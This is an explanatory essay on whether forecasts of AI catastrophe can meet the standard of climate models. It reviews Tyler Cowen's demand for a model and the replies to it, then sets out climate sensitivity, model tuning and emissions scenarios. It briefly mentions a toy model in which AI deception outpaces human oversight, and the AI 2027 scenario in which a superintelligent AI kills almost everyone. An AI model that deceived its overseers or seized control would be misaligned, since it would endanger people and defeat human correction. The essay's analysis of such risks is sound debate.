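# Climate science as a model for forecasting AI catastrophe

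## Why are forecasts of AI catastrophe compared with climate models?

Climate models are computer programs that calculate how the Earth warms as people add greenhouse gases to the air. Critics of AI catastrophe forecasts use these models as a standard, asking why the people who warn about AI have nothing like them. Those people reply that nobody could build such a model for AI, or that climate science took most of a century to reach its current state. An AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, though writers set the threshold differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people who speak of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

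The best-known critic of this kind is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, who appeared on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk in May 2023. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen quoted the show's summary, which said the worriers "need to make a more convincing case for their concerns". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked well-informed people he knew for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said that many models exist for COVID and climate change, and that people who dislike them can still inspect their assumptions, after which the models are "tested against data". But after about twenty years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk (extinction or ruin on a similar scale), he said, "there isn't a single model done". He added that he did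 not want to dismiss the idea, but wanted its supporters to show their models and let others argue about the assumptions.

### The replies

Cowen had asked for equations and data, and one reader responded by building a small simulation. In it, the alignment of AI systems, meaning how far they pursue what people want, rises at first and then falls quickly once the systems' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that they both considered it "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, because the simulation has equations but no data. It works out the consequences of rules its builder chose, and without measurements of deception or oversight to compare it with, the fall in alignment remains an assumption.

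Another participant offered $300 for a narrower model of how much extra capability an AI system gains from each extra unit of resources. Much of the worry about AI concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and the participant used two examples of feedback loops to show why the shape of the capability curve matters. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can also improve itself, but it soon runs out of improvements to find. The participant also proposed a check: if the model implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982, it needs more work.

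Others thought Cowen's request for a model was misguided. One asked how anybody could have modelled, ten million years ago, the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no rising trend of sloth deaths to extrapolate. The threat came from the later invention of weapons, which an observer would have had to imagine. The example shows that a danger can be real even when no model of it is possible, but it doesn't help distinguish real dangers from the many imagined ones that never arrived, which is what Cowen wanted models for. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader with a low opinion of AI risk research also objected to modelling. This reader wrote that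 so little is known about where the technology leads that any mathematical modelling would be "pretense of knowledge" and worse than nothing.

A more practical objection was that equations can't answer some of the questions involved. Nobody has an equation for whether the United States and China will go to war over Taiwan, so analysts run war games and ask specialists. Physicists can calculate how fission works, but not whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb. Even the COVID models combined fairly simple equations for infection, which tracked people moving from susceptible to exposed to infectious to recovered, with guesses about how the public would behave, many of which were wrong. On this view, Cowen could fairly demand equations for the technical steps towards catastrophe but should accept structured expert judgement for the political ones. The reply was that economists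 do model the incentives of companies, regulators and rivals, and that a survey of experts is not a model.

Cowen's claim that there was "not a single model" was also too sweeping. By 2023 researchers had published several quantitative models of how computing power and investment lead to more capable AI and then to faster economic growth. However, these models end with a transformed economy and do not cover how AI might then kill people. For that step, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the danger into a series of conditions that must all hold, though the reader doubted that Cowen would like it.

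### A missing model and a low risk

Participants in the dispute tend to conflate the claim that no adequate model of AI catastrophe exists with the claim that the risk is therefore low. Both claims appear in a column that Cowen wrote for Bloomberg in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and which Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. Cowen sought to reassure readers that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war. He also wrote that the pessimists lack the body of peer-reviewed research that supports climate arguments, and that in another context people might call their case pseudo-science.

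Cowen also has a separate argument for optimism: he expects AI to speed up the science that protects people from other dangers, so he thinks total risk is more likely to fall than rise. But he concedes in the same column that "we don't have a scientific way of measuring" which way the total moves, so the lack of a model weakens his estimate as much as the pessimists'.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an earlier blog post of Cowen's. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would infer that the ship was harmless just because they didn't know what would happen.

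A defender of Cowen might say that things which kill all of humanity are very rare, so the estimated risk from AI should stay near zero without strong evidence. Alexander replied that this depends on which past cases one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped people out, but by his count a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared every time. The first list gives a rate near 0% and the second a rate near 100%, and choosing between them requires an argument about AI, which is what the base rate was meant to replace. He also rejected the argument that extinction has a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, which works only if all hundred are equally likely.

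This is a good argument against treating uncertainty as evidence of safety, but it gives much less support to Alexander's own estimate at the time, a 33% chance of extinction. He advises giving a 50% chance to a statement about which one knows nothing at all. That advice has the same flaw he found in the list of a hundred outcomes, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, "AI kills everyone", "AI rules over everyone" and "AI changes little" cannot each have a 50% chance.

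The weakness of such numbers drew public attention in September 2026. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the uproar to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable".

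Others soon made comparisons like Cowen's. Gold (2026) wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that epidemiologists during COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, while forecasters of AI extinction have nothing comparable. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasted AI forecasts with forecasts of tomorrow's rain, which rest on physics and long records, and called the AI figures hunches with a percent sign. She was also unimpressed by pooled estimates, because in a 2022 exercise with 169 participants, individual estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

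If these critics are right, neither Hubinger's 10% nor a confident 0.1% deserves much trust. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, by the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), takes a position between the camps. It argues that researchers can analyze the risk without past cases by investigating mechanisms, testing components and questioning experts, but that a credible forecast has to define its event, state its assumptions and specify which observations would change it.

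### Who has to prove what

Cowen has kept making his demand, but what would satisfy it has changed. In 2023 he asked for a model, and then for peer-reviewed research. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he complained that people worried about AI catastrophe still refuse to build an academic literature, and said he had offered to referee papers for free. He argued that peer review, market prices and most superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do not support their view, so the "burden of proof is on them". By September 2026 he was asking for predictions that an investor could use.

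The market test is the weakest of these. Cowen reasons that someone who expects the end of the world should bet on turbulence and falling share prices beforehand. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the worriers believe both that AI will become transformative and that this carries some real chance of extinction. Only the first belief matters much to an investor, and it is a reason to buy. The investment advice Yglesias had heard from safety advocates was mostly of the "buy Nvidia" sort. High share prices for AI companies thus fit the worriers' view about as well as they fit the optimists'. Yglesias also thinks it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

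Peer review is a more serious standard, but it takes time. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out good evidence in order to reach verdicts that people with different starting beliefs can accept. Reaching such verdicts is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. AI changes faster than researchers can run experiments on it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in a randomised trial that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, people dropped out or switched tasks because they did not want to risk having to work without AI.

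Cotra believes that AI could kill everyone, but she still wants to keep the strict standard of evidence for policy because she expects that a looser one would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI laws. She doesn't expect the evidence on AI to become nearly as strong as the evidence on greenhouse gases or tobacco, but she hopes for a rougher consensus that forms sooner.

How much proof to ask for also depends on what people worried about AI catastrophe want done. Cowen complained in 2023 that they wanted to "stop a major technology" on the basis of very little confirmed research. That is a serious objection to a halt, which would sacrifice a great deal if the fear is mistaken. It is a much weaker objection to testing AI systems before release or to research into making them safer, and Cowen's column ends by encouraging people to do that research.

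### Terms and causal chains

Some of the confusion comes from comparing different kinds of statement. A savings account is enough to separate them.

- A **driver** is a cause fed into a model from outside, such as the £100 that a saver pays in every month.
- The **response** is how much the outcome changes for a given change in a driver. At 3% interest, each extra £10 a month adds about £1,400 to the balance after ten years.
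- A **projection** is a statement of what follows if the drivers take a stated path: £100 a month for ten years grows to about £14,000.
- A **forecast** is a statement of what will happen, so the forecaster has to predict the drivers too. This saver, who skips three payments every year, will end up with about £10,500.
- A **scenario** is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability: the saver loses a job in year four, empties the account and starts again in year six.

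Most long-range climate results are projections. Modellers calculate the warming for several different paths of emissions, usually without claiming to know how much coal the world will burn in 2070. Hubinger's 10% is a forecast, so it depends on what companies, governments and rival states will do over the next ten years. This difference explains part of the gap that Cowen noticed, and that part would remain even if the science of AI were as good as the science of the atmosphere.

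The most discussed scenario in the AI debate is *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts one of its endings, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. The scenario's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match the full range of human abilities, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

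Climate projections and AI forecasts both follow a chain from causes to harm, and the chains have roughly the same number of links.

| Stage | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Greenhouse gas emissions | Computing power and research |
| First effect | Radiative forcing: the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre | Capability: what AI systems can do |
| Second effect | Higher temperature | Dangerous use by people, or dangerous behaviour by the systems |
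| Outcome | Harm to people and economies | Harm, up to AI catastrophe |

People who argue about AI are often disputing different steps in the argument for catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that AI will reach superhuman capability, because he holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of models has been more capable than the last, and that although progress must level off somewhere, nobody has a good argument for placing the ceiling at human level. Cowen disagrees with Pinker on this step. According to the Cato Institute, he and hundreds of others signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, so his doubts must concern the later step from capability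 to harm. Davila Montenegro also separates these steps, and distinguishes predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone.

Cowen himself accepts that the last step in the climate argument, from warming to its costs, is not solid either. In the 2025 episode he held up climate science as the model of what peer review can do. He said the arguments that the planet is warming "really do hold up", but called the idea that the costs of warming are rising "a much weaker claim".

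## How does a climate model turn measured causes into a temperature?

The part of the climate argument that Cowen accepts, from emissions to warming, rests on a calculation short enough to do by hand. The first step is to calculate, from the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, how far it upsets the Earth's energy balance. The second is to calculate how much the surface must warm to restore that balance. Large computer models follow the same steps in much more detail.

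### From carbon dioxide to forcing

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of the outgoing heat, so the heat that does escape comes from higher, colder air, which radiates less. When people add carbon dioxide, the planet therefore takes in more energy than it gives off. That surplus, counted before the surface has had time to warm, is the radiative forcing. A standard approximation gives it in watts per square metre:

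forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. Before industrialisation the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and by 2025 it contained about 425. The ratio is 1.52 and its logarithm is 0.417, so the forcing is about 2.2 watts per square metre.

The formula is logarithmic because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the heat in the wavelength bands where it absorbs best. Extra gas absorbs mostly at the edges of those bands, so each additional tonne adds a little less forcing than the one before. Every doubling adds the same forcing, whether from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120.

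By this formula, doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put it at 3.93 in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Their figure is higher partly because it includes quick changes in clouds, air temperature and vegetation that happen before the surface warms. Using it raises the estimated forcing from carbon dioxide in 2025 from 2.2 to 2.37 watts per square metre, a small difference compared with the uncertainties in the next step.

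### From forcing to warming

A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the surplus shrinks as the surface warms. The IPCC chapter writes this as one equation:

ΔN = ΔF + α ΔT

ΔF is the forcing, ΔT is the warming and ΔN is the remaining surplus of incoming over outgoing energy. The feedback parameter, α, is how much the surplus changes, in watts per square metre, for each degree of warming. In any stable climate, α is negative.

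If the Earth did nothing but radiate more heat as it warmed, α would be about −3.2, and doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by only about 1.2 °C. But warmer air also contains more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight, and clouds change too. Together these feedbacks cancel much of the extra heat loss, so the planet has to warm further to get rid of the same surplus. After studying the processes one by one, Forster and colleagues put α at −1.16, with a range from −1.81 to −0.51.

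The equation gives equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the most quoted number in climate science. ECS is the warming that remains after carbon dioxide has doubled and stayed doubled for centuries, and the surplus, ΔN, has fallen back to zero. It equals the forcing from a doubling divided by the size of α. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, which corresponds to an α of about −1.3.

Because of that division, uncertainty about clouds has a lopsided effect on estimated warming. The chapter estimates that changes in clouds add 0.42 to α, with a range from −0.10 to +0.94. If everything else stays at its central value, the middle cloud estimate gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C, the low one gives 2.3 °C and the high one gives 6.1 °C. The cloud estimate is about equally uncertain in both directions, but the resulting sensitivity could be about 1 °C lower than the middle value or almost 3 °C higher.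 This is one reason scientists have found it much easier to rule out a very insensitive climate than a very sensitive one.

### The delay in the ocean

This warming is delayed because the ocean absorbs about 91% of the surplus energy. For the next century, the transient climate response (TCR) is therefore more useful than the eventual warming. The TCR is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled, which takes 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate of it is 1.8 °C, well below the eventual 3 °C.

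A model with just two ocean layers can reproduce the gap. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) uses one with a shallow layer that warms quickly and a deep layer that warms slowly. For each degree of difference between them, the warmer shallow layer loses about 0.9 watts per square metre to the deep one. While the deep layer is still cold, this acts like extra heat loss to space, so the surface warms by roughly 3.93 / (1.31 + 0.91), or about 1.8 °C. The modellers chose their ocean values to produce that result, so the model explains the delay but isn't separate evidence for its size.

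The rise in carbon dioxide from 280 to 425 parts per million is 60% of a doubling on the logarithmic scale (0.417 divided by 0.693). Multiplying the TCR of 1.8 °C by 0.60 gives about 1.1 °C of warming from carbon dioxide alone. The result is the same whether a doubling adds 3.7 or 3.93 watts, because the calculation uses only the fraction of a doubling. It is approximate because carbon dioxide did not rise by the steady 1% a year that defines the TCR.

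### What a full climate model adds

The hand calculation treats the Earth as a single point, so it can't predict rainfall in Kenya or even show that land warms faster than the ocean. Measured warming since the late nineteenth century is 1.81 °C on land and 1.03 °C over the ocean. A full model divides the air and the sea into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how heat, moisture and momentum move from one cell to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, the cells in the atmosphere are typically about 100 kilometres wide and stacked in about 50 layers, and the model moves forward in steps of 10 to 30 minutes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* says that a supercomputer needs weeks or months to simulate a century.

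Modellers feed in the drivers, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, aerosols and sunlight. The feedbacks come out of the simulated water vapour, ice and clouds, so α is not an input. Researchers work out the model's sensitivity afterwards, usually by abruptly quadrupling its carbon dioxide and simulating the next 150 years. The model also generates its own weather and irregular swings such as El Niño. Because weather is chaotic, nobody expects the model to correctly predict the temperature on a particular day in 2070. Climate projections concern averages and frequencies, which chaos affects much less.

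Modellers divide the atmospheric part of the program into "dynamics" and "physics", which are misleading labels because both parts contain physics. The dynamics are equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, together with the law that links the pressure, temperature and density of air. The "physics" is a set of parameterisations, which are formulas that approximate everything too small for the grid. For example, a cloud may be one kilometre wide in a grid cell 100 kilometres wide, so the model estimates cloud cover from the cell's average humidity and temperature. The formula comes partly from theory and partly from fitting observations.

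Models also use simplified formulas for how radiation passes through air, but modellers can check those against far more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements of each gas. For clouds, the best available check is less reliable. It is a much finer simulation, which covers only a small area or a short time and still has to approximate the droplets.

According to the IPCC chapter, clouds reflect about 47 watts per square metre of sunlight back to space and trap about 28 watts of heat. On balance, they cool the planet by roughly 20 watts per square metre, about five times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A modest error in modelling how clouds respond to warming can therefore be about as large as the effect the modellers are trying to calculate.

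Once the components are in place, modellers tune them by adjusting uncertain numbers until the whole model fits observations better. The target may be a single process or the global temperature itself. Much of this work depends on expert judgement and trial and error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that published papers rarely report the details. An adjustment in one component may compensate for a fault in another, which makes it hard to trace a bad result to its cause.

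Tuning weakens some of the apparent evidence for models. For example, models generally agree well with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth, but Forster and colleagues point out that some modelling groups calibrate to those measurements, and that large errors remain in particular regions, often because of clouds. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argues that a model's fit to observations gives less reason to trust its future values of the same variable if the fit was obtained by tuning. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl reply that modellers can sometimes legitimately use the same data for both tuning and testing. Frisch's caution seems right for global temperature, because two errors that cancelled in the past can stop cancelling.

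Even the conservation laws often hold only approximately in a model's code. Bimpiri and colleagues examined 30 models in runs with unchanging pre-industrial conditions, where the energy surplus should settle close to zero. Most did not conserve energy perfectly, and the worst leaked more than 4 watts per square metre, which is larger than the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The leaks are nearly constant, so researchers can subtract them and still study how the surplus changes.

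But the case for warming doesn't depend on these details. In 1896, decades before computers, Arrhenius estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by several degrees. The parameterised parts of the models affect estimates of how large the warming is and how it varies from place to place.

### Well-measured gases, badly measured particles

The accuracy of the calculation depends on its drivers, and scientists know some of them far better than others. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and mixes thoroughly, so a modest network of stations can measure it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 average as 425.6 parts per million, plus or minus 0.4. Aerosols, the fine particles that come from burning coal, oil and vegetation, mostly wash out of the air within days or weeks. They vary so much from place to place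 that observing networks are too sparse to give a global average. Many aerosols reflect sunlight. They also change clouds by giving water more particles on which to form droplets, and this effect is larger and less certain than the first.

The 2026 update lists these contributions to forcing between 1750 and 2025:

| Driver | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, methane and other well-mixed greenhouse gases | 3.58 | 3.27 to 3.91 |
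| Ozone | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Aerosols | −0.96 | −1.58 to −0.40 |
| All human drivers, including small ones not listed | 3.10 | 2.35 to 3.83 |

Putting the total of 3.10 into the hand calculation gives 1.4 °C of warming. The update's estimate of human-caused warming in 2025 is 1.37 °C. The match is only partly reassuring, because the IPCC used past warming to help estimate the TCR.

TCR can also be estimated from the warming that has already happened, but the result depends on how much aerosols cool. Human-caused warming of 1.37 °C from a forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre implies a TCR of about 1.7 °C. If aerosols cool as strongly as the range allows, the net forcing is smaller, and the same warming implies a TCR of 2.2 °C. If aerosols cool only weakly, the implied TCR falls to 1.5 °C. Better thermometers wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty is in the forcing.

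The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 made this dispute urgent. In January 2020 an international rule sharply limited sulphur in shipping fuel, and sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. The climate scientist James Hansen believes the cleaner air exposed warming that aerosols had been masking. Hansen (2025) reported that warming since 2010 had been more than 50% faster than the 0.18 °C per decade of the previous forty years.

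Other researchers thought the claimed effect of shipping was much too large. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at shipping aerosol emissions, ocean surface temperatures*, Karsten Haustein of Leipzig University noted that Hansen's team put the forcing from the shipping change as high as 0.5 watts per square metre, compared with the usual estimates of 0.05 to 0.15. The team also argued for a climate sensitivity of up to 4.5 °C. William Collins of the University of Reading objected that aerosol pollution peaked in the 1980s, and that calculations that give aerosols a stronger cooling effect make that decade colder than it was.

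Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, dispute the premise of that objection. They argue that aerosol cooling kept strengthening until 2005, and they claim more than 99% confidence that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C. That confidence is hard to accept because the estimate depends heavily on the history of aerosol cooling, which nobody measured well.

Haustein had expected 2025 to help settle the matter. It was 1.39 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, which was cooler than 2024 and almost exactly in line with the estimated human contribution. Forster and colleagues consider it a normal year for the present level of warming. This counts somewhat against the idea that 2023 and 2024 marked a jump to a hotter path, but one year isn't enough to establish how strongly aerosols cool the climate.

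The evidence for a faster trend is better. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun from the temperature record and found a statistically significant increase in the rate of warming. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (2026) puts the new rate at about 0.35 °C per decade, up from just under 0.2. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, more cautiously reported "some evidence for acceleration". The 2026 indicators update, which separates the human contribution by other methods, puts the current rate at 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The cause can't be identified from a faster trend alone. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Significant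 acceleration of global warming since 2015* (2026) states that the study did not investigate causes and that current climate models can produce an increasing rate of warming.

Satellites provide more direct evidence because they track the energy surplus. It averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that the overall trend reveals little about sensitivity, but that the separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat reveal more. Both have increased since 2001, and models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C show far too small an increase in each. Aerosols could explain this mismatch only if their cooling effect had declined by at least 50% more than estimated.

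Bimpiri and colleagues looked at the average size of the surplus instead and found the best match in models with sensitivities between 3 and 5 °C. However, most of their models underestimated how quickly the surplus has grown, and they could not tell whether wrong drivers, wrong feedbacks or natural swings caused this. Seiji Yukimoto, who led another study that found the same shortfall, suggested in Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* that models may misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols. The new work makes a low sensitivity less believable. It helps much less in choosing between the IPCC's 3 °C and Hansen's 4.5 °C, since both lie within the range that fits the satellite measurements.

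### How other evidence narrows the sensitivity

In 1979 the Charney report, an early American assessment, put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, after three decades of improvements in computers. It narrowed the range in 2021, mainly by combining kinds of evidence that are likely to be wrong in different ways.

Studies of physical processes estimate the parts of the sensitivity separately and combine them. For instance, satellite observations and detailed simulations of low clouds over the subtropical oceans gave strong evidence that those clouds amplify warming. The temperature record provides a firm lower limit on the sensitivity, because a very insensitive climate could not have warmed as much as the real one has. It provides a poor upper limit, partly because of aerosols and partly because the feedbacks may change. The eastern Pacific warmed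 little for several decades, which favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight. If that region warms more in future, the same forcing will produce more warming than the record suggests.

Ancient climates help narrow the upper end of the range of estimates for how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Bubbles in old ice preserve samples of the air, and chemical traces in ice and sediments indicate past temperatures. The air held much less carbon dioxide during the last ice age, so an extremely sensitive climate should have been colder than the traces indicate. This evidence is limited because the temperatures and other influences on the climate, such as the extent of the ice sheets, are estimates, and because feedbacks in a cold world may differ from those in a warm one.

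Researchers also look for something measurable today that correlates with sensitivity across many models, then check which models match the real measurement. They call this an emergent constraint, and the comparison by Bimpiri and colleagues is an example. Such a correlation is convincing only if there is a physical reason for it, because models can share a mistake.

Forster and colleagues combined these kinds of evidence as follows:

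| Measure | Best estimate | Likely range (at least 66%) | Very likely range (at least 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 3 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C | 2 to 5 °C |
| Transient climate response | 1.8 °C | 1.4 to 2.2 °C | 1.2 to 2.4 °C |

The combined evidence is stronger than any single line of it because a sensitivity of 6 °C would require both the cloud studies and the ice-age estimates to be wrong in the same direction. That argument depends on their errors being independent, and scientists have to judge how independent they are. The percentages are also expert judgements rather than the direct output of a formula. The IPCC has high confidence in the other limits for ECS but only medium confidence in the 5 °C limit, and it does not rule out higher values.

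### What a crowd of models can show

Modelling centres run the same experiments on their full models and submit the results to a shared project. Its sixth round, CMIP6, included 89 model versions from 35 groups by 2020, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These versions are not independent, because many models descend from older ones and groups borrow code and assumptions from each other. If several models share a faulty cloud formula, they will agree because they make the same error.

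For years the IPCC mostly weighted models equally and used their average and spread as its projection. That practice became hard to defend with CMIP6, a new round of models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), by researchers who had raised the problem in *Nature*, reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5 °C. More than a quarter were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age were also inaccurate there.

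The overheating came partly from improvements to the models. Modellers had changed how simulated clouds behave outside the tropics to match satellite observations more closely, and in some models this raised the sensitivity. An old error in the clouds had probably been hiding another error elsewhere. In the Nature article *Climate simulations*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but warn that individual improvements can shift their sensitivity in the meantime. Doubt about a model's equations is called structural uncertainty, and running the same model more often does not reduce it.

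The IPCC responded by dropping the simple average for global temperature. It gave more weight to models that matched observed warming and combined them with a simpler model calibrated to the assessed climate sensitivity. This method projected 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the simple average, depending on the emissions path. Researchers can get nearly the same result by keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, though this discards about 40% of the models.

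Researchers disagree about whether to discard the hot models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied to the Nature article in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Carbon Brief also favors keeping them to study unlikely but severe outcomes, because the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5 °C is still greater than 5%. A model that is too hot overall can also simulate other things well, such as drought in the American Southwest, which has little to do with sensitivity.

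Philosophers disagree about how much confidence a result deserves when nearly all models agree on it. Wendy Parker argues that it deserves high confidence only if the models are reliable in a way that is often hard to demonstrate. Corey Dethier thinks it reasonable to assume such reliability for yes-or-no questions unless there is specific evidence against it. Eric Winsberg holds that the right level of confidence depends on the case and on support from outside the models. The hot models fit Winsberg's view best, because scientists spotted the problem by comparing models with thermometer readings and ice-age evidence, and relying on agreement among the models would not have revealed it.

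For many purposes, researchers can avoid this problem by examining each model's results at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, instead of in a given year, such as 2100. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its projections of heatwaves and rainfall at that temperature may still be useful. Researchers then have to estimate separately when the world will reach 2 °C, which depends on future emissions as well as on sensitivity.

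## Where does climate forecasting stop resting on physics?

Physics can't predict future emissions, because people decide how much coal to burn and whether to keep a carbon tax. Economists also rely on judgement when they estimate how much income would be lost at a given temperature, as do scientists when they assess whether part of the climate could change abruptly.

### Future emissions

Climate modellers get their emissions paths from integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the world's economy, energy supply and land use. These models calculate emissions from assumptions about population, economic growth, technology costs and policy. Modelling centres can run their full climate models on only a few paths, so an international group called ScenarioMIP chooses a common set. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and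 colleagues, April 2026) sets out seven new paths for the next IPCC report.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put the final versions through a simple climate model calibrated to the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity. Four of them are listed here with the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5:

| Scenario | Main assumption | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C, with 5–95% range) |
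|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Rapid cuts, with warming back near 1.5 °C by 2100 | 310 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.5) |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Medium | Governments keep the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | No climate policy and rapid growth on fossil fuels | about 7,600 | 4.7 |

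The range for the medium scenario is 1.7 °C wide because of uncertainty about how the climate and the carbon cycle respond. The central estimates for the very low and high scenarios are also 1.7 °C apart, because those scenarios assume different human choices. By this rough comparison, the uncertainty from human choices is about as large as the scientific uncertainty, but only the scientific range has probabilities attached.

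Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities to their scenarios. They require each scenario to be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible, and write that "plausibility is a subjective judgment". Other researchers have calculated probabilities for future emissions, but the ScenarioMIP team thinks those calculations depend on choices the field as a whole doesn't accept. Two older estimates show how widely such probabilities can differ. Hausfather (2019) reported in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that energy experts in one survey gave RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5, a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. A study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that the world would exceed it. The two questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the sevenfold gap.

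The scenarios also leave out any effect of climate change on the people producing the emissions. In the high scenario the world warms by more than 3 °C while harvests, energy use and economic growth carry on as if it had not. Van Vuuren and colleagues omit these effects partly because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate climate damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already contained it. Integrated assessment models also cover too few kinds of damage to represent it properly. The team concedes that the omission matters most in the high scenarios, which it calls plausible only if climate change is assumed to do no harm. A badly damaged economy might burn less fuel, or it might put off replacing its coal plants, and the scenarios can't show which.

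### How a worst case became "business as usual"

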